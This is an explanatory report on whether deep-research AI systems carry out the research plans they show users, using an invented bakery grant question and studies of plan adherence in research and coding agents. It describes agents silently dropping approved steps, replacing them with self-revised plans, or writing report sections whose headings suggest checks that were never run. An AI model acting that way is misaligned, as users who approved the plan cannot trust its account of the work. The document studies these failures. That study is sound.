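# Whether deep-research AI systems follow the research plans they display

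## What is a deep-research system, and what is its research plan?

A deep-research system is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web and reads sources over many steps, and writes a report with citations. Before or during the search, it usually writes a research plan, which is a list of steps to carry out or sub-questions to answer. Several of the best-known products show users this plan and let them change it before the work begins. Few researchers have directly tested whether the plan determines what the system looks for and what ends up in the report.

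Google released the first product called Deep Research on December 11, 2024. OpenAI followed on February 2, 2025, and the search company Perplexity on February 14. In *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*, the software developer Willison (2025) found little difference between the three. Each gathers information from many websites, uses a language model to turn it into a report, and takes several minutes. Anthropic added a similar feature to its assistant Claude in April 2025.

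In the older technique of retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches passages that resemble the question and a model writes an answer from them. According to Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) in the survey *Deep Research*, deep-research systems differ mainly by working in a loop. They break the question down, look for evidence, use it to revise what they are looking for, and repeat the process before writing anything for the user.

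### From question to report

The core of such a system is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that continues whatever text it receives. It cannot open a web page on its own, so it needs tools. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model. In each round, the model writes a request, such as a search query. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. The loop ends when the model writes no more search requests, and a report follows.

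A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long run can exceed that limit. In the system that Anthropic describes, an early version built on Claude Opus 4, the software cuts text off once the window passes 200,000 tokens. Google's product page, *Gemini Deep Research*, describes a window of 1 million tokens and a retrieval system that brings back earlier material. A plan is also text, so if the software cuts it from the window and does not put it back, the plan cannot affect the next search.

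Suppose that a bakery in Lyon with fewer than ten staff asks which grants for replacing gas ovens with electric ones will still be open in 2027. The case is invented. The question contains several conditions, that is, separate requirements that an answer has to meet: the place, the size of the firm, the purpose of the money and the date. The system replies with a plan:

- A. Find national grant schemes.
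- B. Find regional grant schemes.
- C. Check the size limits of each scheme.
- D. Check whether electric ovens qualify.
- E. Check the deadlines for 2027.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, a second survey with the same main title, put this stage into notation. A planning model takes the question $q_0$ and some background context $\mathcal{K}$ and returns a list of subgoals, $\mathcal{P} = [s_1, \dots, s_n]$. For the bakery, $n$ is 5. A query-writing model then turns each subgoal $s_i$ into a set of searches,

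$$Q_i = \mathcal{M}^{\text{ask}}(\mathcal{P}, s_i, \mathcal{E}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the evidence gathered so far. (Their version also lists the model's parameters.) So the queries for step C depend on the whole plan, on step C itself and on the pages already in hand. The formula fixes what goes into the model but not how much each input counts. A model that wrote its queries from the evidence alone, without regard to the plan, would satisfy it just as well.

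A system can produce the list in several ways. In parallel planning, as Shi and colleagues define it, the system splits the question into sub-questions in a single pass, which is fast because the searches can run at the same time. In sequential planning, it writes each new sub-question after seeing the results of the last. In tree-based planning, it explores several branches and abandons the poor ones. According to the survey, the problem with parallel planning is that it treats the sub-questions as independent when often they are not. In the bakery's plan, for example, steps C, D and E are about schemes that the system can find only through steps A and B. A plan written before the first search cannot name those schemes, so even a system that follows its plan closely has to work out most of steps C to E as it goes.

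Google estimates in its documentation for programmers, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, that a typical task takes about 80 search queries, and up to 160 with the more thorough version of the agent. Most tasks should finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is 60 minutes. If the bakery's run were typical, the five approved lines would cover about 80 searches, or roughly 16 per line, and the user would not have approved any of those searches individually.

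The system has to condense what it reads as it goes. In Anthropic's design, a lead agent gives tasks to subagents, each with its own context window, which search in parallel and send back what they found. The lead agent combines the results and decides whether to continue. Once it has enough information, a separate agent goes through the report and the documents and places the citations. A run's trajectory is the recorded sequence of its plans, searches, pages read, notes and drafts.

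### The displayed plan, the working plan and the model's reasoning

People use the word "plan" for three different things, and much confusion about whether a system follows its plan comes from mixing them up.

The displayed plan is the text on the user's screen. The working plan is whatever the software stores and feeds back to the model during the run, such as a file, a task list or a set of instructions to subagents. The model also plans in its reasoning, which current models write out before they act and companies often call thinking. In this reasoning, a model may choose its next searches, postpone a step or drop one.

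All three may contain the same words, but the basic design doesn't require it. In the bakery example, the screen shows steps A to E, but the software might have stored a shorter list in which "eligibility" stands for both C and D. After twenty searches, the model might produce reasoning that national schemes look unpromising and that the remaining effort should go to the region. The user would still see five steps in the original order, with equal weight.

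Anthropic describes a system that plans in its reasoning and keeps a working plan on file, but the description includes no step at which a user sees either. The lead agent thinks through its approach and saves its plan to a store that Anthropic calls Memory, so that the plan survives when the software truncates the context window. After subagents report back, the lead agent can refine its strategy.

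Google's product has all three. The user gets a plan to refine. Google also describes a task manager, which keeps a shared state between the planner and the models that carry out the tasks, and a "thinking panel", where users can follow what the model has learnt and what it will do next. Google does not specify whether the shared state contains the plan as the user approved it or some version of it. The panel probably doesn't show the reasoning itself, since the feature programmers can switch on in the Google agent is called "thinking summaries". Some designers build systems in which the plan binds the later steps, but a system can display a plan without working this way.

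A plan can also be poor even if the system follows it. Zhang and colleagues judge that plans from the language models of 2025 are often brittle when the question is ambiguous, that their steps may be inconsistent with one another, and that an invented step can cause errors in everything after it. They add that developers mostly evaluate planning by whether the final answer is right, which makes it hard to distinguish a good plan carried out badly from a bad plan that the system happened to compensate for. Models have improved a good deal since then, so their plans may be less brittle now, but better models do not solve the problem with this evaluation method.

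### What the products show and let users change

OpenAI gives users the most places to intervene. According to its help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, as of late 2026, ChatGPT may first ask clarifying questions and then proposes a research plan, which the user can edit before the research starts. During the run, the user can watch progress, interrupt to change the focus, and change which sources the system may use. The finished report includes a list of sources and an activity history. OpenAI added plan editing in its redesign of February 10, 2026, according to a release note reproduced in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026), and removed the older mode that March, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A separate OpenAI guide, *Deep research* (2025, updated September 2026), tells users to watch "the running plan" while the system works. The phrase suggests that the plan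 can change after the user has approved it, though the guide does not explain how the running plan relates to the proposed one.

The sequence is similar in the Gemini app. According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, the user enters a question, receives a plan, chooses "Edit plan" if something is wrong with it, and then presses "Start research". When programmers use Google's agent in their own software, plan review and summaries of the model's thinking are both off by default. If the programmer turns plan review on, the agent returns a plan instead of a report, the programmer can send back changes ("less on the history", in Google's example), and the research begins only after approval. Somebody reading a report inside a third party's software may therefore have no way of knowing whether anyone approved a plan for it.

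The French company Mistral AI gives users the finest control over the text of the plan. In its *Deep Research*, users can add, remove or reorder steps, or ask for changes in ordinary language. A widget then shows search summaries and reasoning while the system works through the steps. Mistral AI is removing the chat feature that contains this version over six months and directs users to a replacement elsewhere in the product.

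Claude is the exception among these. Anthropic's help page, *Use research on Claude*, describes searches that build on each other, with Claude "determining exactly what to investigate next", and mentions no plan for the user to read or edit. Anthropic's 2025 launch announcement, *Claude takes research to new places*, describes the process the same way. Claude may still show a plan on screen, but Anthropic does not present approving one as part of the product. Perplexity's product, at least in its original form, falls in between. According to *Perplexity AI launches Deep Research feature for free*, a press report from the launch in February 2025, the agent has a research plan and refines it as it learns more about the topic.

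The companies that display a plan make fairly strong claims about it. Google tells users "You're in control of the plan", and Mistral AI tells them they have "full control" over it. OpenAI recommends editing the plan "so the report stays aligned with what you want to accomplish". Taken literally, the first two claims are about the text of the plan, so they are true of any product that lets users edit it. OpenAI's claim is about the report, and it is true only if an edit affects the searches and then the final text. That has to be tested, because a help page can't establish it.

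The companies' advice on how to ask makes the assumption more important. In Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research*, a member of the product team recommends a quick, simple question, since the user can fix the plan afterwards. A baker who takes this advice might type "grants for electric ovens" and then edit the plan to add the staff limit and the year 2027. Those two conditions would appear only in the plan, and a system that didn't follow the plan closely could lose them. The safer advice, in the documentation for programmers, is to put constraints directly into the request.

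### Four records and the links between them

A run leaves four records to compare: the question, the plan, the trajectory and the report. The displayed plan is the natural one to use, because the user agreed to it. Four links connect these records.

| Link | What one checks | Name for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Question to plan | Does the plan have a step for every condition in the question? | Coverage of the conditions |
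| Plan to searches | Did the system carry out the steps it stated? | Plan adherence |
| Searches to report | Do the findings in the report match those reached in the trajectory? | Process-report alignment |
| Question to report | Does the report answer what the user asked? | Answering the question |

A related term, traceability, applies to single statements. A statement is traceable if one can follow it back to a recorded step of the research.

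Any of these links can fail when others do not. If the plan had lacked step C, the system could follow the other four steps exactly and report its findings accurately, but the bakery might still receive a list of schemes closed to firms of its size. If the plan includes step C but the system never gets to step E, it does not search for deadlines. The plan still covers the question and the report still matches the research, but a user who remembers approving a step about 2027 will probably assume that the schemes in the report passed that check.

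The error can also occur when the system writes its report. Suppose it carries out all five steps and opens a page that gives a 2026 closing date for one scheme, but the report lists that scheme as open. The system has followed its plan perfectly, and a reader who compared the plan with the search history would find nothing wrong.

The link from question to report spans the other three. If the plan covers every condition, the searches carry out the plan and the report reflects the searches, then the report should answer the question as well as the available sources allow. But a report can also answer the question well when one of those links fails. If the plan lacked step C, a search about deadlines might still turn up the size limits, and the system might check them. The bakery would then get a better answer because the system went beyond its plan. A good report is therefore weak evidence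 that the system followed its plan, and a departure from the plan is not automatically a fault.

Comparing the plan directly with the report, without looking at the trajectory, works badly. If the model that writes the report has the plan in its context window, it can use A to E as section headings whether or not the system searched for those items. The bakery could receive a section headed "Deadlines for 2027" that contains only general remarks about how grant deadlines work. A report can also be accurate and well cited throughout but answer a broader question than the user's, such as which grants help small French firms buy cleaner equipment.

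Checking these links by hand takes a long time, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that scores another system's trajectory or report. The judge usually works from a rubric, a list of scoring criteria. The rubric Anthropic describes for its own research feature has five criteria: whether claims match the sources, whether the cited sources support the claims, whether the report covers all requested aspects, whether the sources are good, and whether the system used its tools sensibly. The third tests the link from question to report, but none compares the run with the plan. Anthropic's reason is that agents can reach the same goal by different valid paths, and developers often do not know the right steps in advance. This is sensible for a product that shows no plan. When the user has read and approved a list of steps, however, a judge can compare the run with those steps,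 even if they were not the best ones.

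## How does the plan reach the parts of the system that search and write?

A plan can shape a search only if the model that writes the query receives it, and can shape the report only if the model that writes the report receives the plan, or at least notes organized by the plan. Developers arrange this in five main ways, which differ most in how much of the plan ordinary software enforces and how much developers only request in the prompt, the written instructions a model receives.

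The model in Munin, an open-source assistant that a research group can run on its own computers, made too many tool calls (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026, *MuninAI*). Two attempts to fix this in the prompt failed, so the developers put a limit of 30 calls per answer into the code. A prompt instruction to carry out every step of a plan could fail in the same way.

| Design | Where the plan is | What the writer receives | What the software enforces |
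|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context window | Among everything else the model has read | Whatever is still in the window | Nothing about the plan |
| File | On disk, for a coordinating agent to read | Notes, sometimes with the plan | Which agents can search |
| Statuses | In a record for each sub-question | Notes or findings filed under sub-questions | Where each finding belongs |
| Changing outline | In the latest outline, sometimes with a separate task list | The final outline and its evidence | Varies by system |
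| Trained model | In the model's reasoning, if anywhere | Usually the same context window | Nothing about the plan |

### The plan as text in the context window

In the simplest design, the model writes a plan with steps A to E, which stays in its context window along with the search results that follow. The same model writes each search request and then the report from that context, and nothing else in the system uses the plan.

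Many agents of this kind follow a pattern called ReAct, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves the state of the investigation only implicit in a growing history, and the model has to recover earlier findings from that history while it keeps searching. The paper cites studies in which models had trouble using information from the middle of a long input and did worse as inputs grew. By the fiftieth search, the bakery's five-line plan would be surrounded by many thousands of words about grants.

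Such a run can miss step E in several ways. The software may cut the plan from the context window. The model may keep researching the schemes it finds under steps A and B and start writing before it has searched for any deadline. Or it may find a closing date for one scheme, conclude in its reasoning that deadlines are covered, and move on. In each case the run ends normally, because nothing in the loop checks the plan. The user gets no warning and would have to read the search history to notice that no query mentioned 2027.

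Fischer and colleagues abandoned a related design, an earlier version of Munin's deep-research agent that mixed reasoning and tool calls in one loop with no explicit plan. They report that the model fell into a repetitive series of tool calls, at greater length and cost. This is the developers' experience with one system. It is a reason to write a plan, but because the earlier version had none, it offers little evidence of whether a model will follow a plan in its context.

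### The plan as a file

If the software saves the plan to a file, an agent can load it again however long the run becomes, and can pass it to other agents. NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, part of the documentation for the company's AI-Q software, describes a strict sequence of this kind:

1. A planner runs some searches of its own, so that the plan does not rest on the model's memory alone. It returns the intended form of the answer, the required components and constraints, and a list of self-contained queries.
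2. The software validates the plan's structure and saves it as plan.json.
3. An orchestrator, which is a coordinating agent, reads the file and gives each query to a separate worker. By default, up to six workers run at once.
4. Each worker reads the relevant part of the plan, searches, and returns notes on its findings, sources and gaps.
5. A writer reads the plan, all the notes and the list of captured sources, and writes the report.

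The code enforces some of the limits. The orchestrator has no search tools, so it cannot do its own research, and neither can the writer. By default, the software also removes citations that match no captured source. Other parts of the plan are only advice. The planner lists preferred and fallback search tools for each query, but NVIDIA calls this "prompt guidance rather than runtime tool enforcement", and each worker can use any tool the request permits.

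The documentation describes no step in which software compares the plan with the notes before the writer starts. If the orchestrator left out the bakery's query about deadlines, the writer would receive a plan with five items and notes on four. It could then mention the gap, which would be hard to do with only the notes, but nothing would force it to. If the writer produces no file, the software accepts a report from the orchestrator that has at least 400 characters and a heading. This test does not check whether the report covers the plan.

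The user may never have seen this plan. The system can ask clarifying questions and pass the answers on as context, but the planner writes plan.json separately afterwards. NVIDIA evaluates the agent on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks that several other developers also use. The benchmark's main score, RACE, compares a report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, and a second set of scores covers citations, but neither measures whether the agent followed its plan.

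*Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (Chen and Bao, 2026) describes a looser version of the design. Its system updates old research reports using three agents: a Researcher that coordinates, a Searcher and a Reporter. The plan is a to-do list that only the Researcher has the tools to update. According to the prompt, the list serves "to clearly communicate your full plan to the user". But the prompt also lets the Researcher stop once it has finished the high-priority tasks, when further searching seems to offer little, or after six rounds. It should attempt the other tasks only if the budget allows. If the Researcher gave step E medium priority, every agent could follow its instructions and the bakery could still receive a finished report without any agent having looked for deadlines.

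The plan also loses detail as it passes to the Searcher and the Reporter. The Searcher writes its own search plan for each task and may leave out parts it considers unimportant if it explains why. The Reporter gets the topic, a task description and the writing requirements from the Researcher, but it builds its outline from the evidence notes. It can read files, so it could open the plan file, but it has no instruction to do so. The report's structure therefore comes mainly from what the searches found and, in an update, from the old report.

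Chen and Bao found that a stored structure can have a large effect on a report. They generated reports on the same questions for successive years. When the system started from the previous year's report, the headings of consecutive reports scored 0.60 out of 1 for overlap, compared with 0.04 when it started from scratch. Report quality hardly differed (49.11 and 48.75 on RACE). But the structure in this test was an old report's outline, and they prompted the agents to preserve it. They measured quality, continuity and cost, but not how many tasks on the to-do list the agents completed.

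### A status for every sub-question

Munin's current deep-research agent keeps its plan as a data structure. Each sub-question has an identifier, notes, references to evidence, and a status of open, resolved or unresolvable. The agent picks an open sub-question, searches, screens the results, reads the papers that remain, files notes under the identifier and updates the status. It may also add sub-questions. The run ends when no sub-questions are open or the budget runs out. In a run, the agent retrieves about 100 papers, reads 25 to 30 of them in full, and uses about 35 model calls.

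The agent drafts each section of the report from the notes filed under a sub-question's identifier. It can reorder or merge sections, but it cannot add one without a sub-question because it would have no notes to draft from. Fischer and colleagues conclude from this design that every section maps to a question in the plan, but they did not measure this by comparing finished reports with plans. A sub-question can still end up without a section, and because the agent can add sub-questions as it works, a section may correspond to a question that was not in the original plan.

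In a system like this, step E would begin as an open item and stay on the list even if the run were interrupted. That prevents the easiest way of losing it, but there are others. The budget may run out while E is still open. Fischer and colleagues say that unresolved sub-questions "can be reported to the user", not that they always are. The screening step could also discard the only page with a 2027 deadline. The developers call this kind of error silent and unrecoverable, so they tune the screener to keep doubtful papers and log each one it rejects. Even so, a user who reads only the report could not tell whether a page was discarded or never existed. Finally, the model might find a 2026 date and mark E as resolved. That mistake may be harder to notice than an open item because the list looks complete.

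PANINI-DR, a research system from the University of California, Los Angeles, adds a check before a sub-question counts as resolved. It answers questions and does not write reports, but its way of storing a plan could serve either purpose. The plan is a graph in which the nodes are sub-questions and the arrows show which answers depend on which. At step $t$, the shared workspace has two parts:

$$W_t = (P_t, S_t).$$

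$P_t$ is the plan at that step, and $S_t$ holds the findings, evidence and review status for each node. In the bakery's case, an arrow would lead from the name of a scheme to its deadline. The deadline node would contain a search template, such as "When does [scheme] close in 2027?", and a claim to check, such as "the proposed date is the 2027 closing date of [scheme]". A researcher agent proposes an answer with sources. A separate verifier then judges whether the evidence supports that answer and rules out plausible alternatives, so it should reject a 2026 date.

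If a proposal still fails after five further attempts, the software can record its value in the workspace with a warning, and later steps can use it like any other value. Across three sets of questions, Turali and colleagues found that values with warnings made up 0.3% of resolved sub-questions on BrowseComp-Plus, 1.2% on FRAMES and 6.5% on MoNaCo. These rates are low, but the orchestrator may build on a weak finding because the summaries it normally receives leave out the warnings.

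The final answer can also bypass the plan. If a run ends before the system has resolved the main question, which is the plan's final target, a last model call can write an answer from the material collected. If that fails, the software can use a stored candidate answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, these fallbacks produced 40 of the system's 110 correct answers.

Even careful statuses cover only what the planner wrote down. One test question asked for a short film whose editor had also worked on a 2016 film about solving murders. The plan had an entry for the 2016 film but none for its plot. The system searched using the plot and found the right short film, but the verifier approved the answer without that clue.

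Turali and colleagues also ran the closest available comparison between a structured plan and plain text. They removed the plan from PANINI-DR and left its agents with prose notes. On 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, accuracy was 41.3% with notes and 58.0% with the plan and its linked findings. When the system found a name that was not in the question, it used that name in a later search 77.4% of the time with the plan and 32.1% without it. This is good evidence that stored structure changes what a system looks for. It does not isolate the effect of the plan, because the fuller version also linked findings to sub-questions and allowed revisions. Neither result measures how many planned steps the agents carried out.

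### An outline that changes with the evidence

Some developers treat the plan as a draft table of contents that the system should rewrite as it learns more. In *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the planner can search, write the outline, or stop. Its searches fill a memory bank with evidence, which the planner cites by identifier in the outline. It then uses the new outline to decide what to search for next. The writer receives only the final outline. For each section, it retrieves the evidence cited there, writes the section, and clears that evidence from its context before moving on.

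This ties the report closely to the final outline and hardly at all to the first one. Suppose the bakery's first outline has a section on deadlines, the planner finds little about them, and the second outline replaces that section with one on how to apply. The writer would then follow the second outline exactly, and nothing in the report would show that a section on deadlines had been planned. Revision is common. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4, the planner wrote one outline for 15% of the tasks in DeepResearch Bench, two for 59%, and three or four for the rest.

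These numbers show that the planner revised its outlines but not that the revisions helped, so Li and colleagues go too far in claiming that they invalidate approaches with a fixed outline. A separate test gives better evidence that the revisions helped. For tasks with three outlines, the system wrote a report from each version, and the average RACE score rose from 48.15 to 49.26 and then to 49.55. The gain is small and comes from only about a fifth of the tasks. How the outline reached the writer made a larger difference. Reports scored 50.48 when the writer retrieved only the cited evidence for each section, and 46.02 when it had the whole memory bank in its context. Li and colleagues have fairly good evidence that the final outline affects the writing, but they did not test how much of the first outline survives.

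DualGraph, a system from Microsoft, keeps a graph of people, concepts and the relations between them alongside its outline. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Tale of Two Graphs* that section headings are a poor guide to what information is still missing. In their example, a question about the thinking of Duan, Buffett and Munger, a system with only an outline kept collecting general material on Duan's philosophy and never checked his view of opportunity cost. DualGraph's software looks for weak or missing links in the graph, and a model uses these and the outline to write new searches.

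As evidence arrives, the system adds, revises or removes sections, and the writer works from the final outline. Searching stops when a model's scores for the outline pass set thresholds, or after five rounds. One score measures how well the outline matches the user's request, but the system doesn't check the outline against the plan it began with. With GPT-5, the graph raised the RACE score from 51.17 to 53.08. Shi, Ma and colleagues also found that outlines improved faster with the graph, but both results concern quality, not whether the system followed an earlier plan.

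Baidu's system divides the job differently. According to the DuMate Team at Baidu AI Cloud (2026), in *DuMate-DeepResearch*, it starts with a broad search, writes an outline of the report from the results, and then fixes that outline. What changes afterwards is a separate graph of research tasks. The planner can add tasks, drop unproductive ones and alter the dependencies, although completed tasks stay in the graph. The team's notation shows who receives what:

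$$a_t \sim \pi_P(\cdot \mid x, O, p_t, e_t, \rho^p, \rho^e_t), \qquad y \sim \pi_W(\cdot \mid x, O, e_t, \rho^p).$$

Here $a_t$ is the planner's next set of actions and $y$ is the report. Both the planner $\pi_P$ and the writer $\pi_W$ receive the topic $x$, the outline $O$, the evidence $e_t$ and a fixed set of quality criteria $\rho^p$. Only the planner receives the task graph $p_t$ and the temporary criteria $\rho^e_t$, which point to gaps in the evidence.

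The writer therefore has a list of chapters but no list of the tasks that the planner dropped. A chapter on 2027 deadlines could stay in the outline after the planner had removed the search meant to support it. The system reduces this risk by rewriting its temporary criteria after each round, based on the outline and the evidence. These criteria can trigger another search by the planner. In one logged run, the planner recorded that a task on company cases lacked data for several carmakers and passed the gap to a later task. The log shows both the departure from the plan and the reason for it.

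The DuMate Team presents this record as a way to make the system auditable, and the published logs support the claim that a person can inspect the planning. The team's experiments measured how the quality criteria and the choice of writing model affect the RACE score. Removing the criteria from the writing stage lowered the score from 58.03 to 57.61, and removing them from planning and searching as well lowered it only to 57.53. Replacing the model that writes the report lowered it by up to 2.82 points. The team did not test the system without its task graph or with a different plan.

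### Planning inside a trained model

Developers can also train one model to do the whole job, with no separate planner or writer. The DuMate Team places OpenAI's original deep-research system in a similar group, where a central reasoning engine controls everything. Such a model can choose its searches as it reasons and may never write a separate plan. If the product has the model write a plan to show the user, that plan probably goes back to the model as text in its context window. Step E could then be lost in the same ways as in the simplest design.

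How training affects the link between the plan and the searches depends on what it rewards. According to the DuMate Team's review of other systems, the training signal for one of them, DR-Tulu, comes from rubrics. If a rubric scores only the report, a run that ignores its displayed plan can score as high as one that follows it. Training might still improve plan adherence indirectly, by making the model better at following instructions in general. Developers could also reward plan adherence directly, but they would first need a way to measure it.

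## How often do agents carry out the steps they declare?

In the available tests, agents usually carry out most of a plan, but they complete every step in the stated order much less often. The results depend heavily on the scoring. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) gave partial credit for incomplete runs, and coding agents averaged between 0.72 and 0.92 out of 1 for compliance with a four-phase plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) passed a run only if it contained every planned step in order. Between 12% and 68% of runs passed, depending on the model and the kind of task. Neither group tested a deep-research system. The closest evidence comes from *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, in which Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the errors of an open-source deep-research agent and linked more than a fifth of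 them to departures from its plans.

### Three ways to score a run

The simplest method is a pass-or-fail check by ordinary software. The program that Oota and colleagues wrote deletes any text in the plan that doesn't describe an action, matches each remaining step to the actions in the trajectory by fixed rules, and passes the run if it finds all the steps in the stated order. In one of their simulated household tasks, the plan is to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent looked at two countertops before it found the mug, which the check allows because extra actions between steps don't make a run fail. The agent would have failed if it had left out the cleaning, even if it had done the other five steps.

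Liu and colleagues use formulas that give partial credit. They first label every action in a run with a phase, such as reading files or testing a repair. Let $\Phi$ be the set of $m$ phases in the plan, and $R$ the set of phases that occur in the run, including unplanned ones. In slightly simplified notation, the scores are

$$PPC = \frac{|\Phi \cap R|}{|\Phi|}, \qquad POC = \frac{\mathrm{LIS}(i_1, \dots, i_m)}{m}, \qquad PPF = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup R|},$$

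$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}.$$

Plan phase compliance (PPC) is the share of planned phases that occur at least once. For plan order compliance (POC), $i_k$ is the position at which the $k$-th planned phase first occurs, and LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence of these positions, which can skip any that are out of order. Plan phase fidelity (PPF) falls when the run contains kinds of action not in the plan. The overall score, PC, is the geometric mean of the three, so high scores on two cannot fully make up for a very low third.

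Take the bakery's plan again, with its five steps on national schemes (A), regional schemes (B), size limits (C), electric ovens (D) and 2027 deadlines (E). Suppose that the system does A, C and B, then makes an unplanned search F about tax credits, and writes the report without ever doing D or E. Three of the five planned steps occur, so PPC is 3/5. A first occurs in position 1, B in position 3 and C in position 2. The longest rising series in 1, 3, 2 has two members, so POC is 2/5. The planned and actual steps together make six different kinds, so PPF is 5/6. The overall score is

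$$PC = \left(\tfrac{3}{5} \cdot \tfrac{2}{5} \cdot \tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{1/3} = 0.2^{1/3} \approx 0.58.$$

The missing steps count against this run twice, because POC also divides by the full length of the plan. But a single search is enough for a step to count as covered, and PPF counts each kind of unplanned action only once, so sixty searches about tax credits would lower the score no more than one would.

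Here is how four possible bakery runs would fare under the two methods:

| What the system does | Strict check | Overall phase score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E and an unplanned F | Pass | 0.94 |
| A, C, B, D, E | Fail | 0.93 |
| A, B, C, D | Fail | 0.86 |
| A, C, B, F | Fail | 0.58 |

The strict check fails a run for harmlessly swapping two steps. The phase score gives 0.86 to a run that never looks for deadlines, although the bakery asked specifically about 2027. Neither method weights steps by their importance to the user.

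A judge model can take more of the context into account. Jia and colleagues built a set of judges called Agent GPA (goal, plan, action), one of which scores only plan adherence. It reads the whole trajectory, finds the plan and any later revisions, lists the departures and gives a score from 0 to 3. To score 3, an agent must complete every step and give an explicit reason for anything it skips, reorders or changes. An agent that omits or replaces several steps without a meaningful explanation scores 0, as the bakery run with F probably would.

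If the agent writes a new plan partway through, the judge compares the later actions with the new plan. This is reasonable for finding faults in an agent, but it could mislead a user. If the bakery's system revised its plan to omit step E, gave a reason, and then followed the new plan exactly, it could score well on adherence even though the user never approved that plan.

The plan adherence judge agreed fairly well with people. Jia and colleagues ran it on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and compared its scores with human scores for 59 trajectories. After they merged the two middle scores, the judge and humans matched in 86% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. The judge flagged 58 of the 65 plan adherence errors that people had found, but only 52% of its flags matched an error that people had put in that category. Jia and colleagues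 think its true precision is higher because the human annotators missed some errors. The judge's prompt included a description of the particular agent and examples from its other runs, so the judge might do worse on an unfamiliar product.

### A fixed plan for coding agents

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. The abstract's total is 16,991, apparently because it leaves out some of the repeated runs. Most trajectories came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. The standard plan in SWE-agent's prompt has four phases: navigate to the relevant files, reproduce the fault with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The software does not enforce this plan. SWE-agent's developers wrote it, so the study measures how well a model follows instructions rather than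 its own plan.

The four models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. With the standard plan, Devstral-small had the highest average compliance, 0.92 on the tasks it solved and 0.90 on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest, 0.72 on the tasks it did not solve. Under the scoring formulas, a run that performs all four phases in order but adds one kind of action outside the plan scores 0.93. That is close to the averages for Devstral-small, which often ran the project's existing tests as well as writing new ones. A run that skips one phase and adds another scores 0.77, close to the average for GPT-5 mini. The other three models most often skipped the reproduction phase.

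For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, solved runs were significantly more compliant with the plan than unsolved ones. For DeepSeek-V3 the difference was too small to mean much, and for GPT-5 mini the unsolved runs were slightly more compliant. GPT-5 mini often went straight from reading the files to patching on easy problems, and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. On hard problems, its compliance was 0.83 when it succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. A low score can therefore come from a sensible shortcut as well as from a model losing track of the plan.

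A model can comply with a plan because it would have taken the same steps without it. To test this, Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the prompt and left only the instruction to fix the issue. Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated, in that order, so much of its 0.92 compliance score reflects steps it would have taken anyway. GPT-5 mini did much the same without the reproduction phase. Both models had probably learned this routine in training. The two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched. All four models solved fewer tasks without the plan, but the drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and larger for the DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1. The plan therefore helped the less compliant models most.

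The remaining settings changed the plan in six ways.

When the researchers removed the reproduction phase from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced faults, though less consistently than with no plan, so the plan only partly changed their behavior. Both solved noticeably fewer tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped the phase, but also dropped parts of the remaining plan. Removing validation hurt GPT-5 mini badly because it relied on that phase to find and correct its bad patches. The removal made little difference to DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation anyway.

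Liu and colleagues conclude from these two settings that a poor, incomplete plan does more harm than no plan, even though a capable model might be expected to fill the gaps with what it already knows. Some of DeepSeek-R1's runs are weaker evidence for this. In 349 of its runs without the reproduction phase, the model wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the software could not execute, and the runs ended early. The researchers suspect that the changed plan destabilized the model, but these runs did not fail because the model followed a bad plan to a bad result.

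Adding phases to the plan could also hurt performance. One setting told the agent to run the project's existing tests at the beginning and again at the end, which is good practice among programmers. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already did something like this, and their success barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 did clearly worse and covered less than 60% of the planned phases. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long output from the first tests led it to work on fixing the test environment instead of the fault. Asking for a summary at the end of the run had little effect on three of the models, but DeepSeek-R1 again failed to call its tools properly in most runs.

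The reordered plan required the agent to patch the code before reproducing the fault. DeepSeek-V3 often followed this order and solved 196 tasks instead of 191, but the gain disappeared when the researchers accounted for random variation between runs. Devstral-small kept to the original order. Its order score on solved tasks was 0.75, which is the score for a run that performs all four phases in the original sequence.

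In the last change, the software reminded the model of the standard plan by putting it back into context every five steps, and all four models solved more tasks. The effect on compliance was small. DeepSeek-V3's score rose by 0.02, and the paper describes the other models as steady, although its table shows DeepSeek-R1's score on unsolved runs at 0.42, down from 0.72 without reminders. Perhaps the reminders helped more by bringing the models back from side issues, such as exploring unrelated folders, than by getting them through more phases. Liu and colleagues report this refocusing as one of the benefits. A deep-research system could easily do the same by repeating the plan before every few searches.

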